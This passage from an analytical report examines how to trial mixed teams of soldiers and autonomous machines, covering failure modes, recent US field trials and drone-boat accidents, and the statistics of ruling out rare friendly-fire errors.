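A scripted trial removes much of a team's need to coordinate. If everyone knows that the robots will reach the ridge at 10.15 and the infantry at 10.30, nobody has to ask where the robots are. When the robots get stuck, someone must notice, work out who is affected, tell them and reassign the work. Teams with software members seem to be weakest at these steps. The post-war Patriot tests followed the same pattern.

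The machine's designers also had to imagine the situations it would face. It may have rules for a blocked road and for a lost radio link, but none for a wounded soldier lying on the only other road. A human driver would probably stop and call someone, even without a rule.

A roadblock is a useful compromise between a script and free play, because the organisers give every team the same surprise without telling them what it will be or when it will come. Some runs should contain no surprise, or the soldiers will wait for one and watch the machine more closely than they would in war. Each surprise works properly only once per team, so organisers need several versions of it or new teams.

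### Seven failures and how to provoke them

#### Confusion over modes

The same order can have different effects depending on which mode a machine is in. For example, an order to bring Patriot launchers "to ready" caused one to fire. Operators are likely to mistake the mode after a shift change, or when the machine changes mode by itself and shows this only with a small symbol on a crowded screen. A supervisor who thinks the machine is waiting for permission will not try to stop an automatic attack, even if he could.

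There seems to be no published controlled experiment that isolates mode confusion in a team with an armed machine, so it's hard to say how common it is. A trial could test for it with little effort. Organisers change the mode during a busy moment, freeze the exercise a minute later, and ask each person separately what the machine will do next if nobody touches it. They then compare the answers with the machine's log. A team fails if its members disagree, even if the operator is right, because the others will act on what they believe.

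#### Unclear authority to fire or stop

If a supervisor is distracted, a machine that needs his approval will not attack, but one that he can only veto will. In their minefield simulation, Singh and Szajnfarber modelled a third arrangement, in which the AI overruled the human only when it was at least 10 per cent more confident. All three could be described as human-machine teamwork, but soldiers who move between them need to know which one is in force.

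When several people operate robots together, each may assume that someone else is responsible. The software in Mullins and Fiore's experiment let soldiers swap tasks mid-mission, so the driver of one robotic vehicle could become a lookout for another. This flexibility is useful, but it can at times leave two people, or nobody, watching a robot.

Testers can plant a wrong target a few seconds after a swap of control, have two leaders give the same robot conflicting orders, or remove the commander just as the robot requests permission to fire. The key measurement is how many seconds pass with nobody in charge or with two people who each believe they are in charge.

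#### A machine that outpaces the plan

A fast machine can change its plan before the people around it have learned of the old one. COA-GPT, an AI planner under development at the Army Research Laboratory, could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. But soldiers still need time to read, discuss and pass on the result. Suppose a machine produces 90 options where a staff would normally produce three. Reading them at 20 seconds each takes half an hour, so a hurried commander will probably take the option the machine ranks highest.

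The same problem arises when a robot finishes early. If it clears a building in four minutes instead of ten and moves on, it may enter a street that the mortars are about to shell. To provoke this, organisers can make the machine's task unexpectedly easy, or give it information that causes it to replan halfway through. They then measure how long after the plan changes the machine acts on it, and how long after the change the last affected soldier knows. The team is safe only if that soldier knows before the machine acts. A built-in delay could fix a failure, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made the machine attractive.

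#### Different pictures of the battlefield

Team members can each act sensibly on information that conflicts with what the others have. For example, a drone's camera may show that a bridge has collapsed while the platoon leader's map still shows it standing. She will find out only if the drone's software flags the collapse as worth reporting. A human scout would report it without an order because he knows why the platoon is going that way.

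The machine needs to be given the mission's purpose as well as its target list. The manager of COA-GPT says that communicating intent to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle. His group is trying to make it easier by letting leaders draw on a shared map. Software may improve some kinds of talk but not others. The soldiers studied by Mullins and Fiore used more words that suggest reflection when they had a decision aid, but not significantly more of the words people use to report what they see.

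In a trial, organisers can give one member of the team a vital fact that contradicts everyone else's map. They record who learns it, in what order, and whether anyone acts on the old map in the meantime. Running the test twice, giving the fact once to the machine and once to a soldier, shows whether information passes less reliably from machine to soldiers or from soldiers to machine.

#### Lost communications

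A machine that loses contact with its unit follows its last orders or a fallback rule, even if the unit changes its plan. No fallback rule is always safe. A robot that stops may block the road for the vehicles behind it, one that returns home may drive through friendly positions at night, and one that continues may attack a place the platoon has since captured.

The chat experiment by Cooke and Myers offers only indirect evidence about lost links, since its messages arrived late but were not lost. Trials reveal the most when organisers cut the link just before the commander changes the plan. Organisers should ask the soldiers to mark on a map where they think the machine is and what it is doing, then compare their answers with its real position. They should also restore the link with old messages still in the queue, because a robot that receives an old order to advance after a newer order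 to withdraw might follow the old one.

#### Too many machines per operator

Armies want one soldier to supervise several machines. Military Times reports that two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that a brigade cannot use autonomous systems in large numbers if each needs a soldier's continuous control. But even a soldier who only supervises has limited attention. If each machine needs 15 seconds of it every minute, four machines take up the whole minute, and the soldier has no time left for the radio or for two machines that need help at once.

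*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* tested experienced military drone operators. A team of three with three drones missed 1 per cent of the vehicles leaving the area they were watching, while one operator with three drones and software aids missed 3 per cent. The team and the lone operator missed the same percentages of vehicles entering the area as of those leaving it. The lone operator did better on other measures. He or she reported the same vehicle twice in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the team, and settled into the mission in 3.5 minutes instead of 13. An army might reasonably accept a few more misses to free two operators for other work, but not if a miss means an attack on its own soldiers.

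A trial's results can depend on the difficulty of the task and the type of machine. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one operator with four vehicles was overloaded most of the time, especially when he had to communicate, even though nothing was attacking them. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reported lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring aerial vehicles than when monitoring ground vehicles. Adding vibration or other touch signals to the display improved their awareness without increasing workload.

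Evaluators can't assume that a safe number of ground robots per soldier is also safe for drones. Trials should add machines one at a time until the team starts missing planted errors, then make two machines need help at once. The limit that matters in combat comes from the second test, and it will usually be lower.

#### Too much or too little trust

Soldiers who trust a machine too little may do its work by hand, as some did with armed robotic vehicles in an outdoor exercise described in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*.

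People's trust depends on more than performance. In the search-and-rescue experiment *When robots reshape teams*, commanders trusted a robot navigator, secretly controlled by an experimenter, less than a human one, though their teams found about as many victims with either (an average of 4.2 with the robot and 4.7 with the human). Trust can also decline with experience, as it did in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), where a person again posed as software in the drone task. Trust was lowest in the teams that performed worst, but that doesn't show whether low trust caused the poor results or followed from them.

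*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* measured trust by recording whether 32 people guiding aircraft past enemy fire accepted, rejected or ignored an AI adviser's advice. As the title indicates, the adviser's apparent rank and human likeness affected how much people trusted and blamed it. A trial should therefore use the same voice, name and screen that soldiers will have in the field.

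*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* offers a good model for a trial event. Participants worked with a simulated system that looked for troops in satellite data. It was right 67 per cent of the time in one condition and 84 per cent in the other, but participants weren't told this. They could review the evidence behind each answer or skip it. Testers could do the same with a robot's target labels, lowering their accuracy between runs without telling the soldiers. If soldiers don't check the labels more often when the robot makes twice as many errors, their trust isn't following its performance.

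These trials need soldiers as participants. Kox's *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found that a machine's attempts to regain trust after an error affected military and civilian participants differently. A warning or apology that works on students may have no effect on a rifle platoon, or may lead the platoon to trust a machine it should switch off.

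## What have recent field trials found?

Outdoor trials since 2020 have exposed many hardware and software faults, such as robots that could not judge the depth of a puddle and drone boats that ran into each other. They have produced much less public evidence about how often people miss a machine's mistakes, or how often a mixed team attacks the wrong target. Organisers have rarely published anything comparable to simulator experiments, in which researchers can plant an error and count how many soldiers catch it.

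Most public information about these events also comes from their organisers. Armed forces use "test", "experiment" and "demonstration" loosely, so the table classifies each event by what happened there. Here, "experiment" means an event where the organisers looked for problems but published no pass mark.

| Event | Type | Who supplied the public account |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic combat vehicles, Colorado, 2020 | Experiment | Army leaders and soldiers, on a press call |
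| Robotic combat vehicles, Texas, 2022 | Experiment with an opposing force | The Army |
| Drone boats, California, 2025 | Tests, at least one meant as a showcase | Reuters, from videos and unnamed insiders |
| 101st Airborne's robotic breach, Louisiana, April 2026 | Training exercise | The brigade's commander |
| YFQ-42A drone wingman, California, 2026 | Developmental test | The manufacturer and the Air Force |
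| Project Convergence Capstone 6, California, July 2026 | Experiment with a free-playing opposing force | The Army, allied officers and reporters |
| Project Sandhills 2.0, North Carolina, August 2026 | Experiment, run partly as a demonstration | The Army and visiting reporters |
| Gray Flag, California, 2026 | Demonstration | The Navy's programme office |
| Drone swarm at Grafenwoehr, Germany, November 2026 | Demonstration | Mostly the Army |

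### The robotic combat vehicles

In the summer of 2020, soldiers from the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent five weeks at Fort Carson, Colorado, with four "robotic combat vehicles", old M113 troop carriers converted to remote control and armed with machine guns. Soldiers operated them from two modified Bradley fighting vehicles, while two ordinary Bradleys carried scouts who could get out and enter buildings. The Army wanted a robot to meet the enemy first, to give the people behind it some warning. According to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020), the platoon trained for two weeks, fired live ammunition for a week, and then manoeuvred for two weeks over mountains, desert and a mock town.

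The robots could find their own way around rocks and tree stumps, but not holes. They had no sensor that could tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, so an operator had to take over and decide. The operators sat in another vehicle, so they couldn't feel the robot tilt or sink into soft sand, and they couldn't hear anything because the robot had no microphone. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that Sergeant Matthew Morris, who drove one of the robots, also wanted a better downward view on steep slopes to keep it from rolling over.

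The missing microphone mattered because the Army wanted the robot to act as a sentry, and a sentry has to hear someone stepping on a branch. A test against a technical specification might never have exposed the problem, which is a good argument for involving soldiers early, while such a fix is still cheap.

Other faults needed more work. The software that helped a gunner find targets worked while the robot stood still, but the sights bounced too much when it moved. The Army also had to work out how to pass targets to the gunner from a moving vehicle (Roque, 2020). The radio link reached about 2,000 metres in open country, but much of the terrain where soldiers would most want a robot, such as forest or a town, could block it.

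Each robot needed two people, a driver and a gunner. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new armoured vehicles, wanted one person to control 12 robots by 2035, which would be 24 times as many robots per operator. In the meantime, the Army was considering adding an experienced sergeant to take charge of every two robots, for a total of five people, because operators were also sending reports and arranging the evacuation of casualties.

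Coffman was delighted that soldiers needed only about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. But learning to recognise when a machine has made a mistake is much harder than learning the controls, and the 30-minute figure is little evidence of how long that would take. He also called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional" and the experiment "100% successful because we learned". Almost any experiment would meet that standard, so the result should not count as a pass. A third party was due to evaluate the crews and vehicles, but Coffman gave his verdict before it had reported.

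#### The second experiment

The Army acted on what it had learned. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (U.S. Army, 2021) describes tests in New Jersey of ways to improve the robots' radios. In the summer of 2022, the Army ran a second, larger experiment at Fort Hood, Texas. Soldiers from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry, used 12 robots in four platoons, and soldiers from another cavalry regiment played the enemy.

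According to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), the organisers designed the event to expose weaknesses before the Army fielded a final version, perhaps in 2028. From the first experiment, they identified three technologies that had to mature: a dependable control link, stable sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. A two-person crew could move, shoot and communicate, but long operations put too much strain on it.

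Aliotta was writing for the Army before it had analysed the results. He quotes a technician who had heard soldiers say they were starting to feel comfortable sending the robots on risky scouting missions. He doesn't report how many errors the soldiers caught, so their comfort could be complacency. The experiment used six control vehicles for its 12 robots, the same ratio as in 2020.

#### Cancellation

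The robots never reached the units they were meant for. In June 2024, the Army assessed software for off-road driving, and an official concluded that industry was "nowhere near where people think", according to Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The same basic weakness had appeared four years earlier in the puddles at Fort Carson. The Army still planned to choose one of four manufacturers in about March 2025, but it stopped development that May, as two senior officials confirmed in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*.

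The Army reportedly ended the programme because each vehicle cost almost $3 million and it did not want to depend on a single manufacturer, so this was not a case of trials blocking an unready system. The trials had revealed the technical problems, but no stage had a pass mark that could have forced a decision, and the programme continued for almost three years after the second experiment.

The Army then looked for a replacement costing less than $650,000 (Breaking Defense, *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition*, 2025). It also moved away from its own driving software and awarded three companies about $15.5 million to install theirs on existing infantry vehicles. Soldiers were scheduled to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026 (John, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, 2025).

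Changing the vehicle and the software makes many of the old results obsolete, including those on radio range and obstacle avoidance. What the soldiers learned about their own needs should still apply, since people will have trouble sensing a slope through a screen whatever the software. Staffing also remains a problem. In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), Lieutenant General Robert Rasch asks how the Army can avoid needing four operators for a single robot.

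### Clearing a path through obstacles

An army "breaches" when it opens a lane through mines, wire and ditches so that its troops can attack. Breaching is one of the most dangerous jobs on land because defenders can aim their weapons in advance at the places where attackers must slow down. Coffman had said the eventual goal for the robotic combat vehicles was a breach. By 2026, units were practising breaches with much cheaper machines.

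In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division carried out a robotic breach during a training exercise in Louisiana. A company launched 25 small drones that its soldiers had assembled. News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026) describes how some drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests and wire, while others attacked jammers or dropped smoke. Two ground robots packed with explosives then destroyed the remaining mines and wire.

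Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, said that every target had been struck by the time his riflemen arrived. He said the attack used 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages. This is a promising result, but it comes from a single breach, judged by the commander who ordered it. Another commander would need to know how many drones missed and what happened on attempts that went less well.

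Bell was more critical of the AI his staff used. Although one system processed 25,000 battlefield reports and helped commanders understand the situation, he found large language models poor at planning attacks because, in his view, they don't really understand three-dimensional space. He thought planning still needed a skilled staff. His comment applies to the models available to one brigade in the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

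The plan separated people and machines by time, with the riflemen moving in only after the machines had finished. This is a sensible way to prevent friendly fire, but it meant that the exercise tested little of what makes a mixed team difficult. Most of the danger comes at the handover, when the riflemen have to know that the last charge has exploded and that no drone is still searching for a target. A joint trial could test the handover by delaying one robot or by letting the riflemen arrive early, as the platoon did in the imaginary attack on the trench.

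#### Project Sandhills 2.0

The Army's 20th Engineer Brigade has worked on robotic breaching at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, since late 2022 through the Sandhills Project. An event in June 2026 focused on securing the data links that autonomous machines need to work alongside soldiers, according to *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026). A larger event, Project Sandhills 2.0, followed from 17 to 28 August.

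Soldiers drew routes on a digital map and sent self-driving trucks along them to open a lane. Biesecker's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan* lists an ordinary Ford pickup with commercial driving software, small drones that scouted and attacked defences, and other drones with mine-detection software. For the first time in the project, the engineers also brought a turret with an automated shotgun to protect against enemy drones. The turret could track a drone by sight and sound, but a person had to authorise it to fire.

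Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, reports that the machines cleared the obstacles and that a truck shot down drones within seconds. The operations officer called the result a "fight-tonight" capability. Allums is an Army sergeant, and the Army published his article two days before the event ended. The article mentions no failures, which is unusual for two weeks of work with new robots, explosives and radio links. It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the truck hit every drone or only those in the best runs.

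Sandhills 2.0 was part experiment and part demonstration. Operational soldiers used the equipment and told the manufacturers what to change, as they would in a useful early experiment. But the official account reports only successes, and Defense Daily called the event a "demo". Military Times was more cautious, and argued that the Army still needed a method that a brigade could repeat while an enemy attacked it and disrupted its communications, which would be harder to achieve than a successful demonstration.

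Tougher trials may be coming. The engineers planned to take part in a large exercise at the National Training Center, in the Californian desert, in the autumn. In a separate programme, the Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, and it plans an assessment in early 2027. On 1 October, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for purchase and fielding by fiscal 2028 include breaching. If the assessment shows that operators can't manage the machines under fire, the Army will have little time to change them before then.

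### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The largest of these trials took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 people took part. Troops from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined the US 4th Infantry Division in a simulated war against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, whose job is to play the enemy. The organisers wanted to test more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations.

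The programme included autonomous systems, but its main aim was to validate a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. NGC2 combines data from many sources into one picture of the battlefield and uses AI to help commanders decide faster. Drones and robots send information through the network, so when it fails, they can fail too.

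The network also influenced which equipment was included in the trial. In DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, David Meyer, a senior Army official, says that his staff now first ask whether a new sensor can communicate with NGC2. This makes sense, but it means that the trial left out equipment that had already failed to connect. The share of systems that worked at Fort Irwin would therefore overstate how easily a randomly chosen piece of new equipment could join the network.

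#### What broke

Heat caused many of the problems. Reported peak temperatures range from about 43 to 50.5 degrees Celsius. Lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots performed poorly, and some equipment ran for less time than its manufacturers promised. Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of American reporting, describes soldiers laying wet T-shirts over satellite terminals to cool them. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) reports that heat and wind also disrupted servers.

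Drones lost contact behind hills and rocky ridges, and had to compete with other equipment for radio frequencies. Soldiers often had to control the flights themselves, deal with faults and restore connections. Some systems that manufacturers describe as autonomous needed close supervision. This affects how many soldiers a unit needs, because someone who is cooling a terminal with a wet shirt can't also watch a drone's target labels.

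These hardware faults can affect teamwork. An overheating terminal may cut off several drones at once and freeze the map people would use to locate them. A test of one drone in a cool hangar would not expose this problem.

Some equipment did well. A Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to jam it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. An Altius-600 drone, which Ukraine uses in combat but the British Army does not own, searched for possible targets before someone directed it to one. An uncrewed Canadian Cessna watched from above.

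#### The allied verdict

British and Canadian officers were positive about the trial, including the parts that went badly. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance and strike brigade, thought that a trained enemy with freedom to act made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation. Colonel Jim Howard, the head of the British Army's Experimentation and Trials Group, said that heavy jamming had helped commanders find the limits of new systems and ways to work without reliable communications. Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Straatsma of Canada thought that equipment that had worked in controlled conditions at home still needed to be tested in a harsh environment alongside allies.

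This is useful testimony about method from people who did not run the event, though they had good reason to be polite about their hosts. It fits what happened to the German frigate *Hessen* in the Red Sea, where the weak point was the link between two allied missions.

Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was using the command network, publicly called it ready but unfinished. He admitted that it had not always worked perfectly but said it was considerably better than at earlier events. The Army plans to field it to a first large formation by the end of 2027 and then to other divisions. According to Interia, National Defense Magazine concluded that the results would make the Army reconsider how it powers and integrates its equipment.

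An event of this size makes it hard to learn much about any single system. The organisers tried more than 90 items in ten days, many of them at the same time. If a platoon lost a simulated battle, the cause might have been a drone, a battery, the network or a clever enemy. Capstone 6 was therefore better for finding faults in how systems worked together than for estimating how reliable each one was. Organisers could then recreate those faults one at a time in smaller trials, with enough repetitions to measure them.

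### Live fire and larger exercises

On 12 November 2026, the US Army demonstrated a drone swarm at its Grafenwoehr training area in Bavaria. A drone first dropped smoke over the target. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* (2026) describes how an uncrewed ground vehicle called the R3NEGADE then launched 18 drones, which formed a swarm and attacked autonomously. Soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade carried out another strike with a drone that a pilot steered by camera. A second R3NEGADE carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remotely controlled mount.

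This seems to have been a live-fire demonstration, as Singsit (2026) describes it in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, although some headlines called it a test. The Army knew where the target was and sent the drones at it in a planned sequence. No report mentions anything the swarm had to avoid hitting. According to Dir.bg's *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове (видео)* (2026), one of the Army's own development organisations led the event, with the stated aim of assessing whether such weapons could extend a unit's reach at a lower cost and with less danger to soldiers.

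The demonstration is decent evidence that 18 drones can launch from one vehicle and attack together. Organisers could test whether the drones would be safe near friendly troops by repeating it with inert drones and placing a few friendly vehicles near the target, including one that is not on the map. They could also order the swarm to stop halfway through its attack. Stopping 18 drones is harder than stopping one because the command has to reach every drone.

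Large exercises give people and robots more opportunities to mix, but they also serve other purposes. At African Lion 2026 in Morocco, the US Army trained with 30 partner nations while more than a dozen defence companies showed their products. One product was the ULTRA, a vehicle that drives itself to a place its operator chooses and carries a machine gun the operator fires remotely. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, estimates that two robots replaced about 40 people in one exercise. If that is roughly right, robots could save many lives in a breach. His estimate would be more useful with a count of the people who operated and repaired the robots.

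In another drill at African Lion, an AI platform cut the time needed for a targeting decision from two or three hours to three minutes, according to the officer involved, and a person approved the strike. A trial would also have to measure whether the target was the right one, because a person may check less in three minutes than in two hours.

NATO allies have also trained with such systems in Germany. In June 2022, the US Army demonstrated experimental robotic vehicles during Combined Resolve 17, an exercise with 5,600 troops from the United States and more than 10 other countries (Aliotta, 2022, *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise*). By the Saber Junction exercise in August and September 2026, the training unit had 1,900 drones, and about a dozen Ukrainian military personnel advised the Americans. Roughly half of the 173rd Airborne Brigade's encounters with the opposing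 force began with a drone.

Even so, the Army had not decided how to organise its units around drones. An official told the Associated Press that simply adding drones to an infantry battalion would not be enough (*Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany*). This complicates testing the team before fielding, because a trial of today's battalion with extra drones may not apply to the formation that the Army eventually chooses. But commanders can hardly choose a formation sensibly without trying several, which is another reason to start with experiments that have no pass mark.

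### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A competed for the first production order.

The testing partly resembles a staged joint trial. The U.S. Air Force says that manufacturers run developmental tests, independent evaluations take place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada carries out operational assessments. These overlap in time, so an aircraft does not necessarily have to pass one before starting the next.

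On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company airport in the Californian desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) said the company had paused test flights and was looking for the cause. A review by the company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed about six weeks later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

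The Air Force presented the crash as a sign that it was right to take risks in testing instead of in operations. That is fair, and it strongly supports testing first, because the same mistake beside a crewed fighter could have killed a pilot. The delay was also short, which weakens the claim that safety testing must hold up a programme for years. But engineers can fix an error in an autopilot's calculations relatively easily once they have found it, while changing how pilots rely on a wingman could take much longer.

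The crash provides no evidence about teamwork, because the faulty autopilot only handles basic flying. A fighter pilot would work with the "AI pilot", software that different companies are developing to turn a person's general directions into specific manoeuvres. That software could turn an order into the wrong manoeuvre even if the autopilot worked perfectly.

While the YFQ-42A was grounded, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit flew the competing YFQ-44A on several sorties from Edwards. They were neither engineers nor test pilots, so the exercise met a basic requirement of an operational test. It was meant to improve the procedures for deploying and maintaining the aircraft in a war, not to measure how well a fighter pilot and the drone work together in combat.

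General Atomics had built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production before the crash, and the Air Force planned to choose between the two models by the end of September 2026. Building aircraft during testing saves time if the remaining faults are in the software, but it is expensive if a trial shows that the aircraft itself must change, for example because its pilot needs a sensor that doesn't fit.

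#### Gray Flag

The US Navy is also preparing to fly autonomous aircraft. At its 2026 Gray Flag event at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, a programme office tested software for sending them mission plans. Ceder (2026) reports that staff wrote a plan setting out what the aircraft should do and when, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger, and watched the aircraft carry it out. The Avenger stood in for whichever model the Navy eventually uses.

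The Navy called this a demonstration. According to the programme's manager, it showed that planners could use their existing methods to give instructions to the new type of aircraft. That is a necessary step, but the aircraft only had to follow a script. The next trial could include a change of plan after take-off.

### Drone boats off California

The clearest failures in recent trials happened at sea. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous speedboats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat on its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea built the two boats.

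In a separate test a few weeks earlier, another BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. One problem was that the boats' onboard systems failed to communicate properly with autonomous control software from outside suppliers. This resembles the mismatch between the drone and the platoon in the trench, except that it was between machines.

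The towing accident was more dangerous than the collision because it involved a person. Engineers should be able to physically disconnect a drone boat's engine before anyone tows it, just as they disconnect a robot's firing circuits before soldiers walk in front of it. A crewed boat would normally have avoided the collision by steering around the stalled boat, and its crew would probably have radioed to ask what was wrong. It is unclear whether the second drone detected the stalled boat, or whether anyone on the range had time to stop the drone.

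Afterward, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying control software. L3Harris said that it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy's procurement office for drone boats came under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had dismissed the office's leader before the collision, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint.

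Meanwhile, the Navy kept buying boats. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month. In August, the office under review began accepting proposals for larger vessels that could carry out strikes. Continued buying need not be disastrous if the fault lies in software that the Navy can update on every boat. But if the problem is how the boats and the software fit together, each month of production adds dozens more boats to correct.

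That June, the Royal Navy patrol vessel HMS *Pursuer* had used the same type of BlackSea boat to practise operations against drone boats during an international exercise in the Baltic. Working with a drone boat is harder than practising against one, because crewed boats may have to come close enough for the drone's sudden acceleration to hurt the people aboard.

Without Reuters' reporting, the public would have had a much more favourable picture of the trials. In April 2025, the procurement office praised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats as a major step forward. The July test was also supposed to be a showcase. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. The public learned of the collision because someone gave reporters the video. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*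 (2025) described it as apparently the first prominent accident of its kind, though there may have been earlier ones that nobody filmed.

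## How much can a trial prove?

A trial that ends without any friendly fire puts an upper limit on how often friendly fire is likely to happen, but does not show that it will never happen. The limit depends mainly on the number of runs. A few hundred runs can rule out common faults. Ruling out faults as rare as those behind the Patriot shootdowns would take tens of thousands of runs, unless testers already suspect what triggers the fault and can trigger it on purpose.

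### The rule of three

If n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and it is accurate enough for more than about 30 runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient in their series of operations had died.

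The rule follows from a short calculation. If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p that gives a clean trial only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

The 95 per cent figure means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a trial with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate of 3/n or lower.

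After 300 encounters without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 100. At that rate, the coalition's 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003 would have led to 410 shootdowns. Patriot batteries actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. A trial of 300 encounters would almost certainly have missed a fault that rare.

| The fault strikes once in | Chance that 300 encounters expose it | Clean encounters needed to rule out a higher rate |
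|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 20,500 | 1.5% | 61,500 |

The figure of 1 in 20,500 is rough because it rests on only two shootdowns. The 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000. A sortie is also a crude unit, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft. But even at 1 in 5,700, testers would need about 17,000 clean encounters.

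Carmakers have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

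Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026, but it accumulated those miles by putting cars into service. It uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and later checks that judgement against the mileage. An army would find this harder to copy because an armed robot may not face a real enemy until war starts, while a robotaxi drives in ordinary traffic every day.

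### Triggering the fault on purpose

Testers can do much better if they know when the error is likely to happen. If a battery fires on a friendly aircraft only when the aircraft's transponder has failed, and one flight in 500 has this fault, then 41 of 20,500 flights would have a dead transponder. One of those 41 would end in a shootdown.

If testers switch off the transponder on every test flight, they only have to rule out an error rate higher than 1 in 41. That takes 3 × 41 = 123 clean runs instead of 61,500. The saving comes from splitting the error rate in two:

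P(error) = P(fault) × P(error, given the fault)

The trial measures only the second term. The first must come from another source, such as maintenance records, and any mistake in it changes the result in proportion. If one transponder in 50 fails, the same 123 clean runs can only limit the overall error rate to 1 in 2,050.

The method also requires testers to already suspect what might trigger a failure. Patriot testers had good reason to suspect identification friend or foe (IFF), because it had repeatedly failed in exercises. But the assumption that every shootdown involves a failed transponder fits the Tornado and not the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false missile track and an order to make the launchers ready. A battery could have completed all 123 runs perfectly and still shot down the F/A-18.

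Some triggers of failure are hard to think of until they happen. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes six US F-22 fighters whose computers crashed as they reached the international date line while crossing the Pacific in February 2007. They lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, apparently because the software couldn't handle the change of date. Thousands of flights over the mainland United States would not have exposed the fault, but one test flight across the date line probably would have.

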